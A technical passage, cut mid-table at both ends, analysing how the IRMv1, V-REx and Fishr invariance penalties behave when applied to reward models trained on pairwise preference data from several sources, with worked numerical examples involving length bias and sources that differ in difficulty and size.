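| Model | Bonus for correctness | Bonus for length | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk in new source |
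|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.122 | 0.162 | 0.442 |
| IRMv1 | 2.94 | 2.04 | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.522 |
| V-REx | 2.94 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.199 |

IRMv1 makes the model rely more on length than pooled training does. The IRMv1 solution is not calibrated in either source, but its errors cancel. In source A, when the correct response is shorter, the model gives it a 71% chance of winning, and it wins 68% of the time. When the correct response is longer, the model gives it a 99.3% chance, and it wins 99.4% of the time. The second error is tiny, but it offsets the first because these pairs are far more common and have much larger margins. In source B, both errors have the opposite sign and again cancel.

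V-REx penalizes this model because its risks differ across environments. With any positive length bonus, the model does better on pairs where the longer response wins, and A has more of these pairs, so its risk is lower there. A negative bonus reverses the gap, so the risks are equal only when the bonus is zero.

*Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a method called ICorr for noisy sources, reports the same pattern with squared error. The reliable feature matches the label in 90% of cases, while the spurious one matches in 80% of cases in one training environment and 75% in the other. When the spurious feature matches in only 10% of cases, the loss is 0.30 for pooled training, 0.38 for IRMv1 and 0.18 for V-REx, which equals the loss of the best invariant predictor.

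More sources would not necessarily help. In the preference example, IRMv1 selects the same model with any number of sources, as long as the longer response wins more than 75% of pairs in each source. However, with the logistic loss, this failure occurs only if the good feature predicts more than 92.3% of labels. Code pairs with inserted bugs might meet this condition, but human votes on open-ended responses probably would not.

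The failure is also milder in trained networks than in the exact solutions. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test loss on image data built to produce the failure with squared error. The failure was generally less visible with the logistic loss.

### Combining IRMv1 with V-REx

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) explains why tuning λ cannot fix IRMv1 here. In the preference example, the model with the length bonus and the invariant model both have a penalty of zero, but the model with the length bonus has lower risk in both training sources, so its IRMv1 objective is lower at every λ. The invariant model is not Pareto optimal, because the other model lowers the risk without raising the penalty.

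To fix this, they add the V-REx variance as a third objective. The variance is 0.0006 for the model with the length bonus and zero for the invariant model, so the model with the length bonus is no longer better on every objective. They prove that, for every two-feature problem of this kind, requiring both penalties to be zero leaves only the predictors that the original IRM condition allows.

A third objective adds another weight to tune. Chen and colleagues first train on the average risk alone, then use an optimiser that adjusts the three objectives' weights at each step to reach chosen priorities. In most experiments, they set the relative priorities to 1 for the average risk, 10^10 for IRMv1 and 10^12 for V-REx.

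The table gives their test accuracies on Colored MNIST and on a variant designed to make IRMv1 fail.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Both penalties, adaptive weights | 69.2% | 83.7% |

Combining IRMv1 with V-REx at fixed weights did worse than V-REx alone. With adaptive weights, the combination beat V-REx by less than one point, which is about the spread between repeated runs. These results give little reason to keep IRMv1. The combination helped more on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. Accuracy on the worst group was 56.0% with pooled training, 66.3% with IRMv1 alone, 64.9% with V-REx alone, 74.3% with both penalties at fixed weights and 75.2% with both at adaptive weights.

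### Sources that differ little

Chen and colleagues give another reason to keep IRMv1. They trained models on pairs of Colored MNIST domains. As they made the strength of the colour cue more similar across the two domains, V-REx's accuracy fell more sharply than IRMv1's. They attribute this to the gradient of V-REx's variance penalty, which shrinks as the domains become more similar, while the slope that IRMv1 penalizes in each domain can remain large.

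*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) argues that IRMv1 also weakens in this situation. It proves that if the source risks add up to at most D, the squared slope in every source is at most 2LD, where L limits how fast the slope can change with the scale. A low training risk therefore keeps the penalty small, whichever features the model used to reach that risk. When the sources are alike, a spurious feature can lower the risk in all of them. The bound can be loose for reward models, since L may be as large as a quarter of the mean squared margin, but the problem appears even in a simple example.

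Suppose the longer response wins 90% of pairs in source A and 88% in source B. Pooled training gives a length bonus of 2.09, and the IRMv1 penalty is only 0.0004. A model with no bonus would have a lower objective only if λ exceeded about 790. In a new source where the longer response wins 20% of pairs, the penalty would be 2.08. V-REx does no better, because with a single bonus the variance of the losses across A and B is also 0.0004.

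MM-REx exaggerates the differences between sources by allowing negative weights on their risks. Yoshida and Slavakis propose applying such weights to the sources' penalties instead. This requires a penalty that is an average over examples, so they square each example's derivative before averaging. They then penalise either the largest weighted combination of the source penalties or the sum of those penalties plus a multiple of their variance. They report higher accuracy and better calibration than other IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets.

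On preference pairs, the new source penalty would be E_e[Δ²·σ(−Δ)²]. When labels are uncertain, this can penalize rewards that are already at the right scale. For example, if every margin has magnitude 2 and the model ranks 88.1% of pairs correctly, the model is perfectly calibrated and the original slope is zero, but the new penalty is 0.42. Shrinking the rewards would reduce it.

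## What does Fishr match when each example is a pair?

V-REx summarizes each source with one number, its average loss. IRMv1 also uses one number, the slope of that loss as all rewards are scaled up. For each source, Fishr computes one number per weight, the variance of the loss gradient across individual pairs.

### From mean gradients to their variance

Earlier gradient methods work with each source's mean gradient. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) introduced IGA (inter-environment gradient alignment), which penalises the distance between the mean gradients. Fish, from *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021), favours a large inner product between them, so that a step that helps one source also helps the others. AND-mask, from *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020), updates a weight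 only if its gradient has the same sign in enough sources. The idea is that averaging gradients acts like a logical OR, because a pattern found in one source can be enough to move the weight.

IGA, Fish and AND-mask each have a known weakness. Shi and colleagues point out that IGA changes nothing if the pooled solution is already optimal in every source, since all the mean gradients are then zero. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that Fish's practical algorithm, which visits the sources one after another, produces gradients that fluctuate in direction from source to source. AND-mask can get stuck in "dead zones". For example, if the correct response wins 90% of pairs in source A and 70% in source B, the gradients from both sources raise the bonus for correctness until it reaches 0.85, the best value for B. Beyond that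 value the two gradients have opposite signs, so AND-mask stops raising the bonus. *SAND-mask* (2021) tries to avoid dead zones by also taking into account how similar the gradient's size is across sources.

Ramé and colleagues object that a mean gradient hides how much the examples within a source disagree. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i, and let ḡ_e be the mean gradient over the n_e examples of source e. Fishr computes

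v_e = (1/(n_e − 1)) × the sum over examples of (g_i − ḡ_e)²,

where the square applies to each entry separately, so v_e has one entry per weight. With v̄ as the mean of v_e over sources, the penalty is

(1/m) × the sum over sources of ‖v_e − v̄‖².

### The argument from curvature

Ramé and colleagues motivate Fishr with a measure of inconsistency from the AND-mask paper. Suppose training ends at weights θ*. For each pair of sources A and B, consider the weights θ that can be reached from θ* along a path where A's risk changes by no more than a small ε. The inconsistency is the largest gap between B's risk at such a θ and A's risk at θ*, taken over all pairs. When it is large, the solution depends on a choice of weights that barely changes one source's risk but substantially changes another's.

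If θ* is a minimum in every source, each risk looks like a bowl near θ*, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the bowl's shape. The inconsistency then combines the difference between the risks at θ* with a term that depends on the two Hessians. If the Hessians are diagonal, the second term is ε times the largest ratio of B's curvature to A's. For example, if the curvature along the length weight is 0.1 in A and 0.4 in B, a change in that weight that raises A's risk by 0.01 raises B's by 0.04. If A and B had equal risks at θ* and equal Hessians, the inconsistency would be only ε.

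Hessians of large networks are expensive to compute, so Ramé and colleagues replace them with gradient variances in a chain of approximations:

1. The Hessian is close to the Fisher information, the average squared gradient when labels are drawn from the model's own predictions.
2. That is close to the "empirical" Fisher information, which uses the recorded labels instead.
3. Where the mean gradient is zero, the empirical Fisher information is the gradient covariance, up to a constant.
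4. The diagonal of the covariance, which is the variance, carries most of the information.

The Fishr paper describes the second step as "not fully justified theoretically", because it needs the model's predictions to approach the true label probabilities. The fourth step relies on the observation that Hessians tend to be dominated by their diagonals late in training. The argument also assumes that the risks are bowl-shaped and share a minimum.

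The chain is easier to check for preference pairs. The Hessian's diagonal entry for reward-head weight k is E_e[σ(Δ)·σ(−Δ)·δ_k²], where δ_k is the difference between the two responses in feature k. This entry doesn't depend on which response won, so the first step is exact. The second step is exact if the model gives the right probability for every pair.

Gradient variance and curvature can differ when the model's predictions don't match the win rates, as with the pooled length bonus from the first example. The longer response wins 80% of pairs in A and 50% in B, and the model predicts 65% in both. The curvature is therefore 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23 in both sources, but the gradient variance is 0.16 in A and 0.25 in B. Fishr penalizes this difference in variance, which is useful here because the Hessians are equal for any length bonus, so matching them directly would not remove it.

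As evidence for the approximation, Ramé and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST without a penalty and compared the Hessian's diagonal with the gradient variances. The cosine similarity was above 0.9999 for the classifier weights and above 0.996 for all weights. But cosine similarity ignores size, which Fishr compares. The length example has only one weight, so the cosine similarity is 1 in both sources even though the variance is too small in A and too large in B.

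Later work supports Hessian matching more directly, under certain assumptions. In *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) bound how much further a nearly optimal classifier can fall short of the best possible performance on a target domain than on the source domain. The bound is proportional to the distance between the two domains' Hessians, but it requires both domains to have the same best classifier. In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) also cover domains without a shared best classifier, assuming only that some classifier keeps the gradient small in every domain. They class Fishr as a method that matches Hessians approximately and does not match mean gradients, and they argue for matching both.

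Their guarantee covers target domains that are mixtures of the training sources. In any mixture of the sources above, the longer response wins between 50% and 80% of pairs, so the guarantee doesn't cover the new source, where it wins only 20%.

### Errors weighted by feature differences

A pair's gradient in the reward head is −σ(−Δ)·δ, so its size is the prediction error σ(−Δ) times the size of the feature difference. For weight k, the variance in source e is therefore

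v_e,k = E_e[σ(−Δ)²·δ_k²] − (E_e[σ(−Δ)·δ_k])².

The first term is a squared error that weights each pair by its squared difference in feature k. The second is the squared mean gradient, which is zero if the head is optimal for that source.

For ordinary classifiers, Fishr has an additional component for the bias. The gradient with respect to the bias is the predicted probability minus the label, so its average square is the mean squared error. Ramé and colleagues show that, if the mean gradient is not subtracted, this component is exactly a V-REx penalty on squared errors. They describe the other components as versions of V-REx that weight examples by their features.

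The bias has no gradient in a pairwise loss, so Fishr can't compare risks directly in this way. It can still match them indirectly through the feature weights. Suppose a feature marks bold text, so that δ_k is 1 or −1 when exactly one response has it and 0 otherwise. Let the mean squared error be 0.2 for every kind of pair in both sources. If the responses differ in bold text in 10% of A's pairs and 40% of B's, the first term of the gradient variance is 0.02 in A and 0.08 in B. Fishr penalises this difference even though the model is equally accurate in both sources and may not use bold text at all.

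The list of quantities that Hemati and colleagues derive for methods that match gradients and Hessians together also gets shorter for pairs. A classifier has five: the errors, the errors times the features, and the predicted probabilities alone, times one feature, and times products of two features. Two of these come from the bias alone and a third mixes bias and weights. For pairs, these three drop out, leaving the errors times the feature differences and the probability terms times products of feature differences.

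Real preference data differ a good deal in δ. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between the features of the two responses in each pair on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Reasoning pairs were the closest, often because the responses were nearly identical programs that differed by a single mistake. Safety and chat pairs were much further apart. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew with this distance. A source of code pairs would therefore tend to have smaller gradient variances than a source of chat pairs, even if the model made equally large errors on both.

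### What the penalty does to a length bonus

With length as the only feature, Fishr's penalty does not depend on the length bonus s. The gradient is −σ(−s) if the longer response won and σ(s) if the shorter one won. These two values are always 1 apart, so the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs that the longer response wins. The variance therefore stays at 0.16 in A and 0.25 in B, even if λ increases. IGA has the same problem, since the mean gradients in A and B differ by 0.3 for every s.

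Not subtracting the mean gradient changes the result. The average squared gradient is p(1 − p) + (σ(s) − p)², which is equal in A and B only when the bonus is zero. Ramé and colleagues found that the two versions of Fishr performed about equally on images, and justified the choice on the grounds that mean gradients are close to zero at convergence. No single bonus brings the mean gradient close to zero in both A and B. For preference pairs, the version without the subtraction looks safer, though none of the work described here compares the two on a reward model.

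Fishr does act on length when the model also has a reliable feature. In the example where IRMv1 increased the length bonus, the correct response wins 95% of pairs in both sources, and the longer response wins 90% in A and 80% in B. The table compares the pooled model with one that uses only correctness.

| | Pooled model | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for correctness | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Bonus for length | 1.73 | 0 |
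| Mean risk | 0.142 | 0.199 |
| Variance for the correctness weight, A and B | 0.037 and 0.044 | 0.048 and 0.048 |
| Variance for the length weight, A and B | 0.036 and 0.043 | 0.042 and 0.044 |
| Fishr penalty | 0.0000241 | 0.0000016 |

Of these two models, Fishr favours the one that ignores length once λ exceeds about 2,500, while V-REx does so above about 140. A developer can therefore infer little about a suitable λ for one penalty from a value that works for the other.

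The second model's length weight is zero, but it still has a small penalty because length is among its features and the sources differ in how much a length bonus would help. To remove the rest of the penalty without changing the correctness bonus, the language model would have to stop representing length in the features it passes to the head.

### Emptying the penalty without changing a prediction

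Setting the head's weights to zero makes the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties zero, but usually not the Fishr penalty. Every margin is then zero and every gradient is −δ/2, so the gradient variance in each source is Var(δ)/4. The Fishr penalty is zero only if the variance of δ in every feature is the same across sources. In this respect, Fishr creates less incentive to shrink the rewards than V-REx does.

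Fishr has a different loophole, which is the scale of the features. If the language model multiplies all its features by c and the head divides its weights by c, every margin and prediction stays the same. But this multiplies the gradients by c and their variances by c². The penalty squares differences between variances, so it scales by c⁴. With c = 1/2, the penalty of the pooled model in the table would fall from 0.0000241 to 0.0000015, slightly below that of the model that ignores length. V-REx and IRMv1 depend only on the margins, so this rescaling does not affect them.

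| Change to the reward model | V-REx and IRMv1 penalties | Fishr penalty in the head |
|---|---|---|
| Set the head's weights to zero | Fall to zero | Compares Var(δ)/4 across sources |
| Multiply features by c, divide head weights by c | Unchanged | Multiplied by c⁴ |
| Memorise the training pairs | Close to zero | Close to zero, unless the features become very large |

In an ordinary classifier, shrinking the features does not reduce the bias component of the penalty, because that component depends on the errors and not on the size of the features. A reward model's penalty has no bias component, so shrinking the features can reduce all of it. The model can also shrink the length feature alone and increase its weight to match, so a falling penalty does not show that the model relies less on length. A better check is whether the rewards change when response length changes.

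Weight decay, which penalises large weights, discourages this rescaling but does not rule it out. Xie and colleagues report that the scale of the features also drifts during reward model training, even without any penalty. If the features grew by 20% while the predictions stayed the same, a Fishr penalty would roughly double, which would have the same effect as doubling λ. Xie and colleagues placed layer normalisation, which fixes the overall scale of the features, just before the head. This stabilised the scale, but the distance still differed from one pair to another, and Fishr would respond to those differences.

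Xie and colleagues' own method, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' features, relative to a running average of that distance. In one model trained on 80,000 pairs, this raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7%. Xie and colleagues did not combine NormBT with Fishr, but the same division could be used inside the penalty by replacing the usual gradient with −σ(−Δ)·δ/‖δ‖. Multiplying all features by c would then have no effect. If the mean gradient is not subtracted, the entries for one source would also add up to E_e[σ(−Δ)²], its mean squared error. Two sources with matching entries would therefore have matching mean squared errors, which restores the comparison lost without a bias term.

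This derivation has not been tested as a method. Xie and colleagues warn that normalisation can amplify noise from near-duplicate responses, whose small feature differences may not reflect a real preference.

### Training with Fishr

At each step, Ramé and colleagues' algorithm draws a batch of the same size from every source and computes each source's risk. It then computes each example's gradient with respect to the final layer's parameters and takes the variance of these gradients within each source. After a warm-up period, it adds λ times the penalty to the loss. Each update applies to the whole network, and the final layer's gradients depend on both the features and the head, so the penalty can change both.

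Fishr uses only the final layer's gradients because storing a separate gradient for every example and every weight in the network takes too much memory. For a classifier with 14,343 final-layer weights on top of a standard image network, Fishr added 0.2% to memory use and 2.7% to training time. With 706,905 weights, it added 7.0% to memory use and 6.5% to training time. A reward head has a single output, so with 4,096 features it has only 4,096 weights. Computing its per-pair gradients also requires no special software, because Δ and δ are both available once the model has scored the two responses.

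Estimating the variances is harder than computing them. A pair that the model ranks incorrectly by 2 has a squared error about 55 times that of a pair it ranks correctly by 2, so a few mistakes can dominate a batch. Chance differences between batches also produce a positive penalty when the sources are identical. Ramé and colleagues therefore keep a moving average for each source,

new average = γ × old average + (1 − γ) × variance in the current batch,

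with γ = 0.95 by default, which averages over roughly 20 batches. Only the current batch contributes to the update of the model, so they divide the average by 1 − γ to keep the strength of the penalty independent of γ.

On a version of Colored MNIST with smaller batches, this change raised Fishr's accuracy on the domain with reversed colours from 34.0% to 58.9%, with settings chosen on data from that domain. V-REx gained less, going from 55.2% to 59.9%, perhaps because its statistic is a plain average of losses, which is easier to estimate from a small batch.

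The warm-up mattered less, raising average accuracy over the three domains from 58.6% to 59.8% without a moving average. It lasts 1,500 of 5,000 steps by default, but reward model training is often much shorter. Xie and colleagues train for one pass over 80,000 pairs in batches of 256, or about 313 steps. In a run of that length, a developer who copied the default would never switch the penalty on.

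### Results on Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues tested Fishr on the original Colored MNIST task, where the correlation between colour and label in training reverses in the test domain. They kept the network and all the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues tuned for IRMv1, including a λ of about 91,000, and replaced only the penalty. The last column shows accuracy on test digits without colour.

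| Method | Training | Test | Test in greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRMv1 | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, final layer only | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, all layers except the final one | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

Fishr did better than V-REx by two to seven points, but the highest figure is misleading. A network that ignores colour should be about equally accurate in all three columns. The last version of Fishr is more accurate on coloured test digits than on grey ones, and less accurate in training, so it has probably learned to use colour in the opposite way to the training data. This raises test accuracy only because the test domain reverses the colours. On grey digits, the three versions are about equally accurate. The final-layer version, which is the practical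 one for a large model, comes close to ignoring colour.

Fishr also brought the two training domains' risks and Hessian diagonals closer together, which are the quantities its theory concerns. With the penalty on all weights, the squared gap between the risks was 0.0000038, compared with 0.01 under pooled training. The squared distance between the Hessian diagonals was 0.00027, compared with 0.29. The risks became nearly equal even though colour makes one domain easier to predict than the other. However, part of the pressure towards equal risks came from the bias in the network's final layer, a component that a pairwise loss lacks, so the result on risks may not carry over to reward models.

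Two variations test the approximations. Matching the full covariance in the final layer gave 69.1%, no better than the 69.5% from matching variances alone. Hemati and colleagues estimated the Hessian's diagonal directly and matched it together with the mean gradients, which gave 74.0% in the same setting. But training accuracy was only 61.7%, which again suggests that the network uses colour in reverse. On this small network, their method took about four times as long as pooled training, and Fishr took about 1.7 times as long.

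When they also put 95% of each training domain in one class, test accuracy fell to 35.5% for Fishr and 47.7% for their method. Preference pairs have no direct counterpart to this class imbalance, because swapping the two responses reverses both the label and δ and leaves the loss unchanged.

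## What happens when some sources contain closer comparisons?

Two sources can use the same standard of judgment but differ in how close their comparisons are. One might pair a working program with a broken one, while the other pairs two competent summaries of the same article. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs differ between sources but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In preference data, the input is a pair of responses, so the sources differ only in which pairs the developers collected.

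Real sources seem to differ in how close their comparisons are. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to rate how strongly they preferred one response, from −3 to 3. Scores in the general, science and coding subsets cluster around −2 and 2, which mean "better", while scores in the multilingual subset cluster around zero. The paper suggests that the multilingual annotators, who were supplied by a different company, may hedge more, or that the multilingual prompts may be easier, so the responses differ less in quality. The pairs themselves would be closer only under the second explanation.

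Filtering can also make sources differ in difficulty. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) excluded the 22% of samples whose scores averaged zero after rounding. A source whose developers drop such pairs will look easier than one whose developers keep them, even if both started with the same prompts.

### The correct reward model under each penalty

Suppose that the reward head has a single feature, which equals the true reward, so the correct weight is w = 1. The two responses differ in true reward by 3 in every pair from source A and by 0.5 in every pair from source B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins with probability σ(3) = 0.95257 in A and σ(0.5) = 0.62246 in B. Every preference is recorded correctly, and the worse response sometimes wins only because of ordinary disagreement, which the model allows for.

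In A, the correct model has a loss of 0.04859 when the better response wins and 3.04859 when it loses. In B, the two losses are 0.47408 and 0.97408. The source risks are therefore

R_A = 0.95257 × 0.04859 + 0.04743 × 3.04859 = 0.191,

R_B = 0.62246 × 0.47408 + 0.37754 × 0.97408 = 0.663.

With two sources, the V-REx penalty is a quarter of the squared gap, or 0.472²/4 = 0.056.

The IRMv1 slope for a source is the size of its margins times the difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy. In source A, the model gives the better response a 95.257% chance of being preferred, and that response is preferred 95.257% of the time. In source B, both figures are 62.246%. Confidence matches accuracy in each source, so both slopes and the penalty are zero.

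For Fishr, the mean gradient is zero in both sources because w = 1 minimises both risks. The gradient variance is then the average of the squared error times the squared feature difference. If the better response wins with probability p and the feature difference has size d, this average is d² × [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²], which simplifies to d² × p(1 − p). The variances are

v_A = 9 × 0.95257 × 0.04743 = 0.407,

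v_B = 0.25 × 0.62246 × 0.37754 = 0.059,

and the Fishr penalty is 0.348²/4 = 0.030.

So two of the three penalties are positive for a reward model that is exactly right. The next table shows the same calculation for other margins, always for the correct model.

| True margin | Better response wins | Risk | IRMv1 slope | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.663 | 0 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.582 | 0 | 0.197 |
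| 1.9 | 87% | 0.387 | 0 | 0.409 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.191 | 0 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.040 | 0 | 0.166 |

### Calibration and the choice of pairs

IRMv1 depends on calibration. The true reward is calibrated on every pair, so its slope stays at zero no matter which pairs a source contains.

The risk also depends on how predictable the pairs are. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the expected Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus a weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true win probabilities and the model's, which is zero when the two agree. The constant does not depend on the model, and if some reward model fits the true probabilities, the constant is the source's risk floor. In the example, the divergence is zero in both sources, so the whole risk gap of 0.472 is the difference between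 their floors. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) raises the same objection to group DRO, since comparing losses is informative only if the groups can reach the same loss. It subtracts each group's lowest achievable loss before comparing them.

The risk falls steadily as the margin grows, but Fishr's gradient variance rises to a peak at a margin of about 2.4 and then falls. It is small for near-ties because the feature difference is small, and small for very clear pairs because the model makes hardly any errors. Fishr therefore barely distinguishes sources with margins of 1.9 and 3, although their risks differ by 0.196. Ramé and colleagues give a rough argument that domains with different risks should also have different gradient sizes, because multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its gradients too. That argument fails for these two sources,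 and between A and B the order is reversed, since A has the lower risk and the larger gradient variance.

### What a heavy penalty does to a correct model

A positive penalty does no harm if training cannot reduce it. IRMv1 is safe in this example at any λ because the true reward has zero penalty and the lowest possible risk in each source.

With V-REx, the outcome depends on λ. Both source risks are at their minimum at the correct weight, w = 1, so the V-REx gradient is zero there for any λ. But moving w slightly in either direction raises A's risk faster than B's, because the curvature is 0.407 in A and 0.059 in B, and this narrows the gap between the two risks. Once λ exceeds about 2.8, the narrower gap reduces the weighted penalty by more than the worse fit increases the risk, so w = 1 becomes a local maximum of the objective. At λ = 10, the objective is lowest at w = 0.09.

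Shrinking the rewards preserves the rankings, but V-REx can ruin them when the model has a second feature. Suppose that in each pair from A, one response, chosen at random regardless of quality, uses British spelling, while no pair in B differs in spelling. As λ tends to infinity, the best model keeps w = 1 and adds a bonus of 3.6 for British spelling. This raises A's risk to 0.663, the same as B's, and the model now ranks half of A's pairs incorrectly. It still has a lower V-REx objective than a constant reward, whose risk is 0.693 in both sources. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges more generally that the method can force equally bad predictions everywhere because it cannot distinguish underfitting from inherent noise.

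Fishr does not push w away from 1 here because, as with the length bonus, the gradient variance of a single feature is the same for every w. The penalty instead affects the language model that computes the feature. The language model could equalise the variances by compressing the feature until the differences in A were 2.3 times those in B, instead of six times. If the head kept the correct margin in B, the reward model would then give the better response in A a 76% chance of winning, although it actually wins 95% of the time.

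### The case for reacting to difficulty

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* nevertheless counts sensitivity to covariate shift as an advantage over IRM. When the relationship between input and label is the same everywhere, every predictor is invariant in the paper's sense, so a method that only enforces invariance offers no improvement over pooled training. But a model with limited capacity or limited data can't fit every input well, and pooled training favours the common ones.

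The paper illustrates this with a model that cannot distinguish two kinds of input, A and B, and must guess. Suppose mistaking A for B gives a loss of 3, and the reverse mistake gives a loss of 1. If A makes up 10% of one training source and 20% of another, both pooled training and group DRO produce a model that always guesses B, with risks of 0.3 and 0.6. In a new source where 80% of inputs are A, its risk is 2.4. Guessing B a quarter of the time is the only strategy with equal risks in the two training sources. Its risk is 0.75 in any mixture, including the new one.

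The experimental evidence comes from three variants of Colored MNIST. All keep the misleading colour cue, and each adds a different imbalance between the two training domains:

- In the class variant, the share of digits from 0 to 4 differs.
- In the digit variant, the share of 1, 2, 6 and 7 differs, with 0 and 5 removed so that the classes stay balanced.
- In the colour variant, red and green each come in two versions, and the share of each version differs.

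A parameter p sets the imbalance, from 0.5 (no imbalance) to 0 (domains with nothing in common). With the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRMv1, V-REx was significantly more accurate than IRMv1 in all three variants.

To check whether poor settings were to blame, the paper tried 340 random combinations of settings for each value of p, varying the network's width, the learning rate, and the penalty's weight and timing, among other things. It counted a run as successful if test accuracy was above 50% and below training accuracy. The second condition excludes models that had learned the colour cue in reverse. Under strong imbalance, IRMv1 never beat chance. V-REx did so in 4.4% of runs in the class variant and 23.7% in the digit variant, both at p = 0.1, and in 2.0% in the colour variant at p = 0.2. Under mild imbalance, IRMv1 succeeded more often than V-REx because V-REx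 more often learned the colour cue in reverse.

V-REx leads under strong imbalance, but its success rate of 2.0% is only about seven runs in 340, and a developer without test data would have trouble finding them. More importantly for preference data, the variants change which digits appear but not how predictable they are. The digit variant resembles two preference sources with different mixes of topics, but no variant resembles a source of clear pairs alongside a source of near-ties.

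Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, confirm the other half of the argument, that IRM offers no advantage here. They prove that under pure covariate shift, IRM and pooled training reach the same solution with unlimited data and need similar amounts of data to approach it. On their covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST, neither method was clearly better. IRMv1's insensitivity to which pairs were collected protects a correct model, but it does not help a model that fits a difficult source poorly.

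### Close calls or underfitting

A source can have a high risk because its comparisons are close or because the model has not yet learned to judge them. On pairs with a true margin of 0.5, even the correct model has a risk of 0.663. A model has the same risk on a source with true margins of 3 if it has barely learned to judge that source and gives its pairs margins of only 0.07. V-REx assigns the two sources the same weight. The extra weight is useful for the second source, whose risk could fall to 0.191, but the first source's risk is already as low as it can go.

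In the first case, even a mild penalty makes the estimate of w less precise, because it shifts weight toward near-ties, which carry little information. At the true reward, the gradient variance also measures how much information one pair gives about w, so a pair from A gives about seven times as much as a pair from B. At λ = 1, V-REx weights A by 0.53 and B by 1.47. With equally large samples, this raises the sampling variance of the estimated w by about 23% compared with pooled training.

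Clear preference pairs are easier to learn from, both in theory and in experiments. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reward lost by choosing responses with an imperfect reward model. Without any assumption about clarity, the bound grows with the cube root of the model's squared error. As preferences become perfectly clear, it becomes proportional to the squared error. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.22 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect on synthetic data by spreading the true rewards out evenly while keeping their order. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few pairs, but helped less as the data grew.

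In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model after multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The score on RewardBench rose from 91.5 to 92.7. This weighting shifts weight towards clear pairs, whereas V-REx shifts it towards the source with the higher risk. The experiment used one dataset, so it does not show how to weight one source against another.

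However, small margins alone are a poor reason to neglect a source. Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear reward heads on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on pairs from one of these, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP, a dataset of forum posts, had the smallest average margin, 8.8 compared with more than 10 for the others. But its accuracy was 78.4%, higher than the 74.0% and 74.8% of the models trained on two safety-oriented datasets. The paper attributes this to SHP's better coverage of the kinds of comparison in the test set.

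Extra weight also does not always help when a hard pair contains a learnable preference. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The study ranked pairs by their loss under models that had not trained on them. Including the hardest pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%, and flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. Close calls could explain that result, since flipping a nearly random label leaves it nearly random. But larger models benefited from more of the hard pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, and one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. Some of the pairs were apparently too hard for the smaller model, and a larger weight in the loss would not have increased its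 capacity.

A developer can distinguish these cases before choosing a penalty. If a larger model, or one trained only on the difficult source, reaches a clearly lower risk on held-out pairs from that source, the original model was underfitting. Repeated annotations also help. If annotators judge independently and follow the Bradley–Terry model, two of them agree on 91% of pairs with a true margin of 3, but on only 53% of those with a margin of 0.5.

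## What happens when one source is much larger than the others?

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that public preference datasets range from about 10,000 to 300,000 examples. If a developer pools source A, with 75,000 pairs, and source B, with 5,000, the imbalance affects how much each source counts in the loss and how accurately a penalty can be estimated from a batch. It also makes B easier for the reward model to memorise.

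### Gains that come from reweighting

Pooled training gives source A 15 times the influence of source B, whereas V-REx starts from the mean of the source risks, which weights them equally. Switching from pooled training to V-REx therefore changes the source weights as well as adding the variance penalty, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

In the length example, the longer response wins 80% of pairs in source A and 50% in source B. The table shows the two changes separately. In the new source, the longer response again wins only 20% of pairs.

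| Objective | Length bonus | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk in new source |
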